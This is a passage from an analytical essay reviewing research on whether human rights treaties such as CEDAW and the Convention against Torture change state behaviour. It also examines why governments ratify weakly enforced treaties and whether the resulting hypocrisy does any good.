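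For most of the worldwide treaties, she found no statistically significant difference. Where she did find one, ratifiers did worse than expected. Ratifiers of the Genocide Convention had worse genocide scores only in the model that adjusted for each country's usual level, and ratifiers of the Convention against Torture had worse torture scores only in the model without that adjustment. Among the regional treaties, members of the American torture convention scored worse than expected on torture, and members of the European Convention on Human Rights did so on fair trials. Two favourable regional results did not hold when the model changed. Her method is better at showing the direction of a difference than its size, so "worse" could mean only slightly worse.

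Full democracies, which she defined as states with the top score on a ten-point scale, were a partial exception. Those that had joined the relevant treaties did better than expected on civil liberties and on women's share of seats, and a slightly wider group of democracies did better on genocide. But full democracies that had ratified the Convention against Torture did worse on torture. When she included states scoring 6 or more, only the favourable result on genocide remained.

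Hathaway warned that these results do not prove that treaties do harm, and she could not rule out that governments with worse records were more inclined to join. But she suggested that treaties might do harm because a government gets credit for ratifying and so faces less pressure to change. This explanation depends on why governments join, which her scores cannot measure.

Goodman and Jinks (2003), in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*, criticized both her measures and her inferences. They argued that ratification is only one step in a longer process by which a state adopts a norm. A government may reform its law first so that it already complies when it ratifies, and the improvement then falls in the years before ratification. Egypt similarly reformed its nationality law before withdrawing its CEDAW reservation. They also objected that a state that opens up to scrutiny can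 appear to have a worse record because outsiders see more of what its police do.

Hathaway had anticipated part of the second objection. When she scored the State Department's reports, she found that they tended to be more lenient towards a government for a while after it ratified, which would hide abuses rather than exaggerate them. This is a good answer to the charge that the State Department was harder on ratifiers, but a weaker one to the possibility that journalists and local organisations found more to report once a country had opened up. She acknowledged a separate problem with her measure for women. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women requires that women be eligible for office on equal terms, and a state can meet that duty even if voters elect almost no women.

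Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found a similar pattern in their 2005 study of 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They too used a five-point scale, built mainly from State Department reports, and controlled for past repression, income, trade, democracy and population. States that had ratified more of the six main UN treaties tended to have worse records. Longer membership in the Convention against Torture was associated with more repression, as was longer membership in CEDAW. Only the convention on racial discrimination showed no clear relationship.

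The scale covers murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment but not marriage, nationality or pay, so the CEDAW result cannot show whether the treaty made women more equal. The negative relationships weakened once the researchers allowed for differences between years. At least part of the apparent harm from treaties therefore reflected the period, because states had ratified more treaties in the later years, when monitors were also recording more repression.

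Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called their findings a "paradox of empty promises" because they found a hopeful relationship alongside the discouraging one. In every version of their main analysis, states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations treated people better. They argue that governments ratify for show, and that activists then use the norms in the treaties to press for change. Countries where people can freely join such organisations may also treat people better for other reasons, and the controls for democracy and wealth only partly address this.

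Both this study and Hathaway's assumed that a treaty's influence grows steadily with each year of membership. *Justice Lost!*, by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, dropped that assumption, since officials may need years to retrain the police and reform may come in bursts. They followed states that were repressive when they ratified and found no effect distinguishable from zero at any interval from one year to fifteen. The most violent governments had roughly an even chance of improving, whether or not they had ratified. The margins of error were wide enough to include modest help or harm, and the researchers allowed that treaties might have kept some governments from getting worse.

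### What people at home can do with a treaty

*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) gives the most developed argument that treaties do help. It focuses on people inside a country rather than the government that signs, and describes three ways they can use a ratified treaty. First, the decision to ratify can put a subject before a legislature that would not otherwise have taken it up. Second, lawyers can rely on the treaty in court, especially where courts treat treaties as part of national law. Third, the treaty can encourage people to organise, because a government that has publicly accepted a right finds it harder to dismiss those who claim it.

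Simmons's account depends on citizens thinking it worthwhile to press for their rights, not on sincere governments or foreign pressure. She treats their expected gain as the value of winning a right multiplied by the chance of winning it. People in a stable dictatorship have a great deal to gain but almost no chance, while people in a stable democracy have a good chance but already enjoy most of the rights in the treaty. With invented numbers, a gain worth 10 with a 2 per cent chance gives an expected value of 0.2 in the dictatorship, and a gain worth 1 with an 80 per cent chance gives 0.8 in the democracy. In a country between the two, a gain worth 6 with a 40 per cent chance gives 2.4. So treaties should matter most in countries that have had some experience of democracy but cannot take it for granted.

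Her results fit this prediction. *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) reports that she examined thirteen agreements and found that seven were associated with better practice, mostly in states that had been neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies throughout the post-war period. She also traced individual cases, such as the Colombian campaign that cited CEDAW, among other arguments, against the country's total ban on abortion. The Constitutional Court ended the ban in 2006.

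Simmons dealt with selection effects by using factors that make a state more likely to ratify but should not affect its conduct directly, such as its legal tradition and how many of its neighbours had joined. Hathaway had looked for such a factor but had not found one. The method depends on the choice of factor, and neighbours' ratifications are a doubtful one. If a whole region is becoming freer, a state's neighbours may ratify at the same time as its own police improve.

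Simmons and Hathaway seem to disagree about democracies, but their categories overlap. Spain was a dictatorship until the 1970s and a full democracy soon afterwards, so it could support both findings. Simmons's theory is also consistent with *Justice Lost!* on stable dictatorships, where it predicts that treaties will do little. Her theory is harder to reconcile with Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's finding of no clear benefit among repressive states, even the more democratic ones. In their full sample, however, the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights did work better in democracies and where civil society was strong.

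This argument depends on courts, which cannot protect every right equally well. Lupu (2013), in *Best Evidence*, reasons that judges need evidence to rule against a government, and some abuses are easier to prove than others. If a ministry closes a newspaper or bans a church, the order itself is evidence and many people can testify to it. If officers torture a man in a cell, they are often the only other witnesses, and they control the records. Lupu found that joining the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved respect for the freedoms of speech, association, assembly and religion through the courts, but found no such improvement for protection from torture and killing. Hathaway's most discouraging results, and those of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, came largely from abuses that are hard to prove. By the same reasoning, a court should find it easier to strike down a discriminatory nationality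 law than to stop violence inside a marriage.

Other researchers have found that treaties work better in states with capable bureaucracies, or with legislatures where more actors can block the government. These conditions are plausible, but Chilton and Posner warn that researchers can choose among many treaties, outcomes, groups of countries and statistical models. Some combinations will make treaties look effective by chance, so a finding that depends on a particular condition deserves more trust when someone predicted that condition in advance.

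### Stricter monitors

All the scores from annual reports may miss improvements, because monitors may learn of more abuses over time and count practices they once let pass. Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 prisoners in 1985 and 600 in 2005, but monitors hear of a larger share of the cases in 2005 because they have more local contacts. If they write that torture is "frequent" in both years, the score stays the same although torture has fallen by 40 per cent. Many more states had ratified treaties by 2005, so this error would make the years after ratification look worse than they were.

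Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, built a correction for this.

1. He combined 13 measures of repression. Some are judgements taken from the annual reports, such as whether torture was frequent. Others record events, such as genocides, mass killings and political executions.
2. He assumed that each country has a true level of repression in each year, which nobody observes directly but which influences all 13 measures.
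3. He treated the records of events as a fixed yardstick, because researchers compile them from many sources and can revise them as new evidence appears.
4. He let the standard behind the judgements change from year to year. If mass killings become rarer while the reports stay equally grim, the model infers that the monitors have become stricter.
5. From this he estimated a score for each country and year, running from roughly −3 for the most repressive to 3 for the least, with a margin of error.

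The uncorrected scores show little progress over the period, while the corrected ones show a clear improvement from about the 1970s. Ratifiers of the Convention against Torture looked worse than other states on the uncorrected scores, but they look better on the corrected ones. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2018), Fariss reported positive relationships between ratification and respect for human rights for all six of the main UN treaties.

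The model's weak point is the set of recorded events it uses as a baseline. Cingranelli and Filippov objected in 2018 to its design and to how much it extrapolates from limited data. Most of the recorded events are killings, often on a large scale, so if a government stopped massacring people but went on torturing them, the model would overstate its progress on torture. The correction is still hard to dismiss, because monitors did gain better access and came to expect more of governments over those decades. Treating a flat line of reports as proof that nothing improved means assuming that monitors judged 1980 and 2005 by the same standard.

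Fariss's findings also do not show that the treaties caused the improvement. He was testing how to measure repression, and he found positive relationships between treaty ratification and respect for human rights, which both rose over time.

### A trend older than the treaties

Chilton and Posner centred their criticism on this shared rise. Countries almost never leave a treaty once they ratify it, so their years as a party come after their years outside. If conduct improves slowly for reasons such as growing wealth, the later years will be better whether or not the treaty did anything. Chilton and Posner plotted several measures for the ten years before and after states joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture and CEDAW. Where there was improvement, it had generally begun before ratification and did not visibly speed up afterwards. They also found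 that countries' scores on Fariss's scale in 1980, before the Convention against Torture existed, accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between countries in 2000.

They then tested seven pairings of a treaty with a relevant outcome, including three outcomes for women under CEDAW. A simple comparison of the years when states were in and out of each treaty showed a statistically clear improvement in five of the seven pairings. Fewer pairings showed one when they accounted for past trends, which they did in five different ways.

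| What the model allows for | Clear improvements, out of seven |
|---|---|
| The previous year's score | Three: repression under the Convention against Torture; women's social and political rights under CEDAW |
| Each country's usual level and worldwide changes from year to year | One: women's political rights under CEDAW |
| The same, plus a separate trend for each country | One: repression under the Convention against Torture |
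| Only changes from one year to the next | None |
| Effects that build up over five years | None |

Even these five positive results, out of 35 tests, might have been luck. To check, Chilton and Posner randomly shuffled the ratification years among countries a thousand times and reran each test after each shuffle. If a treaty has a real effect, its true dates should give a stronger result than nearly all the shuffled ones. Four of the five results fell within the range that random dates often produced.

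This is strong evidence against reading a simple before-and-after comparison as proof that treaties work, but weaker evidence that they do nothing. A treaty that works gradually through schools and courts would produce a slow upward trend, and a model that gives each country its own trend may count that improvement as part of the country's trend rather than as an effect of the treaty. Chilton and Posner acknowledge that the year-to-year model is an even harder test, because a treaty must produce results almost at once to pass it. They also did not test for effects that depend on the type of regime, so their results leave Simmons's main claim untested.

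### What CEDAW has changed

Only the result for women's political rights under CEDAW passed the shuffling test, and it passed narrowly. The estimate was in the most extreme 10 per cent of those from random dates, but not the most extreme 5 per cent. The political rights score comes from CIRI, a widely used dataset. It runs from 0 to 3 and covers rights such as voting, standing for office and petitioning the government. Chilton and Posner found no comparable result for women's economic rights, which cover equality in hiring, promotion and pay.

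Researchers with more favourable findings report a similar order. In *The CEDAW Effect* (2014), Englehart and Miller found that the convention improved women's political rights and, less strongly, their social rights, but found no gain in economic rights. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Lupu accounted for selection effects in a different way. He estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties from the full list of those it had joined, much as one might infer a legislator's politics from a voting record, and then compared ratifiers with similarly inclined states outside the treaty. On that comparison, CEDAW improved respect for women's rights, while the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture had no clear effect on the rights they cover.

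A government can give women the vote or reserve seats for them by passing a law, and anyone can see whether it has, but equal pay depends on thousands of private employers. This difference may explain the order of the results better than the text of CEDAW does, since CEDAW requires equality in all these fields.

Hill and Watson (2019), in *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, questioned the assumption that stable democracies have little left to gain from such treaties. The assumption is reasonable for torture, which most of them seldom practise, but much less so for women's equality, since old democracies still had discriminatory laws and practices well after CEDAW was adopted in 1979. Hill and Watson found that CEDAW had its clearest effects in the more democratic states. So the kind of country that benefits most from a treaty may depend on which right the treaty protects.

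Two problems make all these estimates of CEDAW's effect less certain. Nearly every state has joined, so researchers have few non-members for comparison and rely heavily on comparing the same country before and after ratification, the method most easily distorted by trends that began earlier. The usual coding also records only whether a state has ratified. It counts Saudi Arabia, despite its reservations, the same as a state with none, and it counts a state that has excluded article 16 and leaves its marriage law unchanged as a case in which CEDAW failed. Estimates based on this coding could therefore understate the convention's effect in states that have accepted all of it.

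### How much is settled

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022) reviews 224 studies of treaties on many subjects. It concludes that treaties on trade and finance generally worked and that most others, including those on human rights, did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed promise of making a treaty more effective.

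That last finding matters for a proposal to add an enforcer, but selection effects complicate it too, since states may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply. Hathaway found that the worse a government's record on torture, the less likely it was to have accepted the optional article of the Convention against Torture that lets other parties complain about a state. States that accepted it had a better average torture score (2.06, against 2.85 for the rest), but once she allowed for their other characteristics, their conduct was no better than expected. A review of treaties that states chose to make enforceable cannot show what would happen if someone enforced the others.

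Even researchers who disagree about the effect of ratification agree that many governments break human rights treaties they have ratified. The trend looks better after Fariss's correction, but some governments still torture. The average effect of ratification remains in dispute. It may well be close to zero for torture in stable dictatorships, and the best evidence of a benefit is for women's political rights and for freedoms that courts can readily protect. The number of breaches may matter more for an AI enforcer than the average effect. If it had begun work in 2003 with the monitors' reports, it would have had cause to act against dozens of governments at once.

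## Do states join these treaties because enforcement is weak?

A state that tortures people after ratifying a ban on torture has violated the treaty, but the violation does not show why it ratified. The government that ratified may have meant to comply but failed to control its police, or it may have lost power to a party with other plans. The premise that states accept demanding values because they expect weak enforcement is true of a government only if it would have stayed out, or insisted on weaker terms, had it expected the treaty to be enforced.

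The best evidence comes from cases where the duty stays the same but the enforcement changes. If states join treaties because enforcement is weak, governments with bad records should join a treaty but decline its complaints procedure. They should also hesitate more to join when their own judges and newspapers are likely to hold them to the treaty, and when its obligations are more demanding.

But weak enforcement cannot be a government's only reason for joining. A government that joins takes on little burden when enforcement is weak, but it usually takes on none by staying out. It must also have something to gain, and explanations of ratification differ mainly over what that is. The premise depends on whether that gain would still be worth joining for if enforcement were certain.

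### Cheap approval

In her 2002 study, Hathaway argued that where monitoring is weak, other countries reward governments for the positions they take rather than for what they do. In *The Cost of Commitment* (2003), she proposed that the cost of joining a treaty is the cost of changing one's conduct multiplied by the chance of having to change it. In an example with invented numbers, a dictatorship might put the cost of ending torture at 100 and the chance of having to end it at 1 per cent, so joining costs it 1. A democracy with a few brutal police stations might face a cost of only 20, but independent judges and a free press could raise the chance of having to change to 50 per cent, so joining costs it 10.

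To test this, she grouped countries by how much torture the State Department had recorded between 1985 and 1987, when the Convention against Torture was new. She then compared countries' decisions to ratify the convention with their decisions to accept its optional article 22, which lets individuals complain to the treaty's committee. The percentages are shares of all observations, each covering one country in one year.

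| | Ratified the convention | Accepted individual complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracies, less torture | 24% | 4% |
| Non-democracies, more torture | 40% | 6% |
| Democracies, less torture | 57% | 40% |
| Democracies, more torture | 62% | 6% |

Democracies joined the convention at about the same rate whether they tortured much or little, but those that tortured more hardly ever let victims file complaints. Non-democracies hardly ever allowed complaints, however much they tortured. The figures do not control for wealth, region or anything else, but they are consistent with the premise.

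The complaints protocol to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights fits this pattern less well. Among democracies, 61 per cent of those with fairer trials had joined it, compared with 65 per cent of those with less fair trials. Hathaway suggests that the procedure was too slow and too little used to deter states from joining. By 1999, the Human Rights Committee had received 873 complaints in 22 years, from countries with a combined population of more than a billion. Her explanation is plausible, but she offered it after seeing the result.

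*Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway 2007) later added the missing controls. It followed more than 160 countries and estimated how various conditions changed a state's chance of ratifying in any given year. A worse torture record made no clear difference to whether the least democratic states joined the Convention against Torture, but among the most democratic states, each step up a torture scale from 0 to 2 cut the chance of joining by roughly 30 per cent. Hathaway found much the same for CEDAW, using the gap between men's and women's literacy as a rough measure of inequality. The pattern was absent in one of her two tests on the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

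So a bad record deters governments from joining mainly where someone in the country might enforce the treaty. This is good evidence that expected enforcement affects the decision to join, but weaker evidence that governments join for praise, since it measures only what they stand to lose.

### Rewards that rarely arrive

If governments ratify treaties for approval or money, someone has to provide it. In *Rewards for Ratification*, Nielsen and Simmons (2014) looked for evidence that anyone does. They compared states that had ratified the Convention against Torture, the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, or the complaints procedures of either with similar states that had not, over the six years after ratification.

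Aid did not clearly rise after any of the four commitments. Of 448 alternative versions of the aid analysis, 16 supported the idea that donors reward these commitments. Ratifying the covenant raised the chance of a trade agreement with an existing party by 2.5 percentage points, and accepting complaints under the torture convention raised it by 2.6, but trade itself did not grow. Officials in Norway and Germany, both generous donors with a strong interest in human rights, said that aid did not depend on ratification.

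Praise was almost as scarce. In 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010, Nielsen and Simmons found 16 that praised a country for ratifying or carrying out a human rights treaty, and 31 that criticised a country for breaking one. They also read all the US State Department briefings that mentioned a country around the time it ratified, and the only mention of a ratification was in a complaint about Cuba. Amnesty International did not criticise countries any less for having ratified.

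Governments may still ratify because they wrongly expect rewards, although one would expect them to learn from experience. The study also leaves out at least one real inducement. As Hathaway points out, states must ratify several human rights treaties to receive the European Union's trade preferences, but Nielsen and Simmons tested trade agreements rather than preferences the Union grants on its own. Their results still make it harder to explain ratification as an easy way to win foreign approval. Many governments gave up little by joining, but foreigners gave them little for it, so the benefit was probably domestic.

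### Dictators and the ban on torture

Weak enforcement explains why dictatorships that torture a lot are no less likely to join than those that torture less, but it doesn't explain why, in Hathaway's table, they joined considerably more often. Hathaway had allowed for this because ratifying may relieve the pressure on them to improve. However, Nielsen and Simmons found no reduction in Amnesty's criticism after ratification, and two other studies look to domestic politics for what these governments gain by joining.

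*Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland 2008) argues that dictatorships with several political parties are more likely both to torture and to join the Convention Against Torture. In a dictatorship with one party or none, few people dare to oppose the ruler, so the police torture fewer people. Where a dictator tolerates several parties, more people defy the limits on dissent, and more of them are tortured. Those parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, such as ratifying the convention. Ratification is a small concession only because the dictator expects to go on much as before, so strict enforcement would remove this motive for joining.

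Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that autocrats sign to convince opponents that they won't give up power. When a ruler signs and goes on torturing, he becomes easier to prosecute if he loses power. Only a ruler determined to stay would accept that risk, so his opponents conclude that resistance is hopeless. In line with this, Hollyer and Rosendorff report that autocrats who torture heavily are more likely to sign, and that those who sign stay in office longer and face less opposition.

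This mechanism requires a little enforcement. If signing the convention carried no risk, it would not show the ruler's resolve, and if enforcement were certain, the ruler could not go on torturing. But an opposition movement seems unlikely to learn much from a signature when the police already demonstrate the regime's resolve every night. Rulers who are secure for other reasons also have less to fear from signing, which could explain why signers stay in power longer. Vreeland's account assumes less about the people involved and seems more likely.

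### Sincerity and miscalculation

Many governments ratified because they agreed with the treaty and thought they already complied with it, so they gained nothing from weak enforcement. Hathaway (2007) found that among states with no recorded violations, each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale raised the chance of joining a treaty or complaints procedure by 10 to 54 per cent.

A government that sincerely favours equality may still not be ready to change its tax law, its inheritance law and its churches' employment practices by a fixed date. A country can be free of torture, but none has eliminated discrimination against women "in all its forms", as CEDAW requires. Even sincere members of CEDAW may therefore have relied on weak enforcement, perhaps without thinking about it.

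Other governments misjudged what they were joining. Chile under Augusto Pinochet ratified the Convention against Torture in September 1988, days before a plebiscite on his rule. Ten years later, British police arrested him in London at Spain's request. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that he had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and the United Kingdom were all bound by the convention. He went home in 2000 on health grounds, without standing trial in Spain.

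He probably would not have ratified had he foreseen this. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, allows for governments like his, which want short-term relief from criticism and discount the trouble that comes later. They fit the premise that states join because they expect weak enforcement, although their expectation turned out to be wrong.

### Treaties and their complaints procedures

Seven of the main UN treaties let a state join without accepting complaints from individuals, so we can compare how many states join with how many also accept complaints. CEDAW's figures below are for February 2026, and the others are approximate totals from the mid-2020s.

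| Treaty | Parties | Parties accepting complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 175 | 115 |
| CEDAW | 189 | 116 |
| Convention on disability | 190 | 105 |
| Convention against Torture | 175 | 70 |
| Convention on racial discrimination | 180 | 60 |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 196 | 50 |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 175 | 30 |

None of these procedures ends in a binding judgment, yet between a third and five-sixths of the parties have not accepted each of them. Delay explains some of this, since the procedures for children's rights and for economic and social rights opened only in the past two decades. But the convention on racial discrimination has offered its procedure since 1965, and only about a third of its parties have accepted it.

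Some of the rest seems to be inertia, with many governments accepting whatever arrangement requires no further action. Under the Convention against Torture, a state must opt in before complaints can be brought against it, but confidential inquiries into systematic torture apply unless the state opts out when it joins. Only a small minority, including China, Israel and Saudi Arabia, have opted out of inquiries, although a finding of systematic torture is more embarrassing than a single complaint. About 150 of CEDAW's parties have likewise not opted out of having disputes referred to the International Court of Justice, perhaps because they never expected anyone to use that option.

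The Optional Protocol to CEDAW bans reservations, but article 10 lets a state refuse the inquiry procedure when it joins. Few states besides Bangladesh, Belize and Colombia have done so, probably because governments that worried about inquiries stayed out of the protocol altogether. Bangladesh also has a reservation to article 2 of CEDAW itself, so it accepted complaints under a treaty after exempting itself from one of the treaty's central duties.

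States sometimes refuse a complaints procedure for reasons other than fear of enforcement. The United Kingdom accepts complaints under CEDAW but not under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, even though people there can already take many of the same complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. The number of CEDAW parties that have not joined its protocol, 73, is therefore at best a rough guide to how many would object to real enforcement.

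### Texts that ask for more

In *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter for Ratification?*, Mulesky, Sandholtz and Zvobgo (2024) held enforcement roughly constant and counted the demanding obligations in the ten core human rights treaties. They found that states were less likely to ratify treaties with more of these obligations. This matches the earlier finding by Zvobgo and colleagues that states reserve more often against demanding provisions.

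These findings support a mild version of the premise, in which governments expect some pressure to comply and accept as many duties as they think they can tolerate under it. They count against the more cynical version, in which treaties have no force, because governments that were sure a treaty would never be enforced would have no reason to care how much it required. If the mild version is right, more enforcement should mean fewer members or lighter duties.

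Ten treaties is a small sample, and they differ in subject as well as in difficulty. The convention on migrant workers imposes many duties and has only about 60 parties, none of them a major Western destination country. Governments may have avoided it because its duties are heavy or because they dislike its subject, and it is hard to tell which by counting obligations.

### Who joined the International Criminal Court

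The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its prosecutor can open a case against a member's leaders without their consent. If states join these treaties because enforcement is weak, governments with violent armies and weak courts should keep away from the court.

*Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) argues that some states joined the court because it could punish them. The states that joined most readily were peaceful ones with accountable governments and, more surprisingly, states with a recent civil war and few checks on their leaders. The paper argues that a government of the second kind cannot persuade rebels that it will stop committing atrocities, because nobody at home could punish it. Joining a court that can punish it makes the promise more believable.

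*Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (Chapman and Chaudoin, 2013) reports nearly the reverse on the same question. In its analysis, non-democracies with a history of civil violence were among the least likely to join the court, and peaceful democracies, which need it least, were the most likely.

Both studies reach the same conclusion about peaceful democracies and differ over a fairly small group of violent states. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda joined in 2002. Sudan and Syria signed the statute but never ratified it, and Myanmar has not signed it. The states that did join may not have expected to face enforcement themselves. Uganda soon asked the court to investigate the rebels it was fighting, and the court relies on governments to make arrests. Colombia joined in 2002 but used a clause that exempted its war crimes from the court's jurisdiction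 for seven years. These cases suggest that some governments wanted a court to prosecute their enemies, so their decision to join is a poor guide to whether they would accept an enforcer that treated both sides alike.

### Europe's binding court

The European Convention on Human Rights is the hardest treaty to explain if states join because enforcement is weak. All 46 members accept binding judgments from a court that hears complaints from individuals. The system also appears to improve compliance. *Complying with human rights* (Hug and Wegmann, 2013) compared the UN, American and European systems and found that countries could improve their records where monitoring and enforcement were both strong.

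Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, used the confidential records of the negotiations in 1949 and 1950 to find out which governments had wanted a compulsory court. New or recently restored democracies, such as France, Italy and West Germany, favoured one. Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, whose democracies were much older, resisted. He argues that a court works as insurance. A new democracy gives up some freedom of action so that a future government with dictatorial plans will face an obstacle it cannot easily remove. A country confident of its own institutions would give up the same freedom for protection it doesn't think it needs.

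The insured governments agreed because of enforcement, the opposite of what the question assumes. But this motive seems limited. Nielsen and Simmons find Moravcsik's argument compelling but note that wider support for it is not especially strong. Hathaway found that new regimes, democratic or not, were quicker to ratify most UN treaties. Yet of her observations of democracies with more torture, 78 per cent were of regimes less than ten years old, and only 6 per cent were of states that had accepted individual complaints. Most new democracies that still had violent police were evidently not eager to be bound that tightly.

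The founders also submitted to the court gradually. As a compromise, they made both the court's jurisdiction and the individual's right to complain optional. Sweden, which had opposed a compulsory court, was the first to allow individual complaints, in 1952. Britain accepted both in 1966. France, which had argued for the court, ratified the convention only in 1974 and let individuals complain only from 1981. Its army had tortured prisoners during the Algerian war, which was presumably one reason for the delay. A new protocol made both clauses compulsory only in 1998, after every member had accepted them voluntarily. By then governments could use decades of judgments to guess what the court would require of them.

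Later members had another incentive. The Council of Europe, which runs the system, effectively requires its members to ratify the convention, and the European Union requires candidates to have joined it. Hathaway argues that the benefits of belonging to these institutions far outweigh the burden of complying. For an eastern European government in the 1990s, accepting the court was part of gaining access to the European market and a place in Europe. The UN offers no comparable benefits to a state that joins CEDAW.

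Europe's governments also agreed on less in the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. They could not settle the rights to property, education and free elections in time, and moved them to a separate protocol. The convention bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other rights it contains. In 2000 the Council of Europe opened Protocol 12 for signature. It bans discrimination in any right set out in national law and by any public authority, and the court can enforce it. Only about 20 of the 46 members have ratified it. France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom have not, though all four have promised in CEDAW to end discrimination against women in every field.

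This is probably the closest to a direct test of the premise for women's equality, because the same governments accepted a broad duty overseen by a committee and declined one overseen by a court. The two duties differ, however, because Protocol 12 covers discrimination on any ground, including nationality and religion, and some governments may fear those claims more than claims by women.

### Where the premise holds

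The claim that states join because enforcement is weak is most convincing for autocracies with poor records. Their records did not deter them from joining, and few of them allowed complaints under the torture convention. The main domestic benefits that researchers attribute to them, a concession that requires little of them or a show of resolve, would disappear if someone enforced the treaty. The claim is wrong for new democracies whose governments fear their successors more than they fear a court, at least while that fear lasts.

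It is harder to tell whether older democracies join because enforcement is weak. They have little to lose from strict enforcement of a ban on torture, but their response to Protocol 12 suggests they would be much more careful about a general promise of equality. CEDAW is such a promise, so weak enforcement probably matters more to the states that join it than to those that join the torture convention, and it matters to Sweden and Germany as well as to Saudi Arabia.

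Any estimate of how many parties CEDAW would have if enforcement were certain is a guess, because nearly all the evidence comes from small differences in enforcement, such as adding a committee's recommendation where there was only a report. An enforcer that acted on every breach would be a far larger change than any researchers have been able to observe.

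## Does the gap between promise and conduct do any good?

Weak enforcement may be one reason so many states belong to CEDAW, and some scholars of international politics think the wider membership was worth having. They usually call the gap between promise and conduct hypocrisy, but people use that word for three quite different things.

One kind of hypocrisy is insincere promising, as when a dictator ratifies the ban on torture to placate the opposition but expects his police to carry on as before. Another is falling short of a standard one really holds, as when a government wants equal pay but fails to achieve it. This is hardly hypocrisy, just as a smoker isn't lying when she tells her children not to smoke. People also call it hypocrisy when a government applies a standard selectively, for instance by condemning torture in a rival state while overlooking it in an ally, even if its own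 police torture no one.

Hypocrisy slack comes mainly from insincere promises. Selective application is more a cause of slack than a form of it, because it determines which governments are pressed to keep their word.

### Serving two audiences

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, describes international politics as "organized hypocrisy", in which rulers endorse norms and then act on other grounds. He took the idea from Nils Brunsson, who studied how organisations behave. Leaders have to satisfy groups that want different things, so they offer words to some and actions to others. The norms also conflict, so a government that endorses both universal human rights and non-intervention in other states' affairs will eventually have to break one of them.

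Krasner classes human rights treaties as "conventions", agreements that rulers join voluntarily and without making them conditional on what other parties do. He reports that by September 1987 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania had each ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments then in existence, while the United Kingdom had ratified 15, Switzerland 8 and the United States 6. Krasner suggests that the Soviet bloc may have ratified out of pure cynicism or to impress third parties, and that other governments join because they think it is what a modern state does.

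This explains why the gap persists, but it doesn't show that the gap is useful. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, comes closer to defending the gap, at least for a state as dominant as the United States then was. Such a state needs others to accept its power as rightful, and it wins their acceptance by committing to principles and institutions it will sometimes want to ignore. Unrestrained hypocrisy would destroy that acceptance, but she argues that judicious hypocrisy lets the state combine its ideals with its interests.

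In *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, Farrell (2013) presents an essay he wrote with Finnemore that calls hypocrisy the "lubricating oil" of the American-led order. One of their examples is nuclear weapons. The United States has pressed many countries not to build them, but it tacitly accepted Israel's and agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation with India after India had built its own. To be consistent, it would have had to break with two partners or stop opposing the spread of nuclear weapons, and ending its opposition might well have left more countries with bombs. Farrell and Finnemore later made the argument more general in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, which holds that a United States without ideals would make the world "cowardly and vicious", while one that refused to deal with any government that did bad things could not get much done.

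This is a reasonable defence of selective application by a great power that has to trade one aim against another. It is a much weaker defence of a government that promises equality to women and withholds it, because that government usually has no comparable foreign crisis to manage. The defence applies to CEDAW mostly indirectly, when other states keep quiet about an ally's treatment of women because they want its help with something else.

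### Having to argue from principle

Another defence is that hypocrisy can restrain people while they are still negotiating. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, studied the conventions that wrote the American constitution of 1787 and the French constitution of 1791. According to Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Elster thought that even purely selfish delegates had reason to speak the language of the common good, because they needed to persuade colleagues who had no stake in the matter. A delegate who gives a general reason then has to stay fairly consistent with it, or others will see that he picks his principles to suit each occasion. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

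The vote to adopt CEDAW fits this account. Governments would have found it awkward to argue in the General Assembly that wives should obey their husbands, and none voted against the text in 1979, although many later filed reservations to its central articles.

But the language of principle does not always change the outcome. In an earlier article, Elster observes that large parties drafting a constitution tend to want majority voting and defend it as good for stable government, while small parties want proportional representation and defend it as more democratic. Each side asks for what it would have asked for anyway. Still, Elster thinks some of this talk is sincere. In Czechoslovakia after 1989, Václav Havel's movement chose proportional voting for the first free elections even though majority voting would probably have given it a landslide. Elster adds that people can gain by selfishly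 invoking the public interest only because some people sincerely care about it.

His comparison of the two assemblies also shows how an audience can change a debate. The Americans, who met in secret, were freer to change their minds, and they also struck hard bargains, including one between the slave states and the trading states. The French met in public and always argued in terms of the public interest. Yet many spoke and voted against their convictions, because radicals insisted on roll-call votes and circulated their opponents' names in Paris. So an audience may produce nobler language but a less honest agreement, and some ratifications of CEDAW fit that description.

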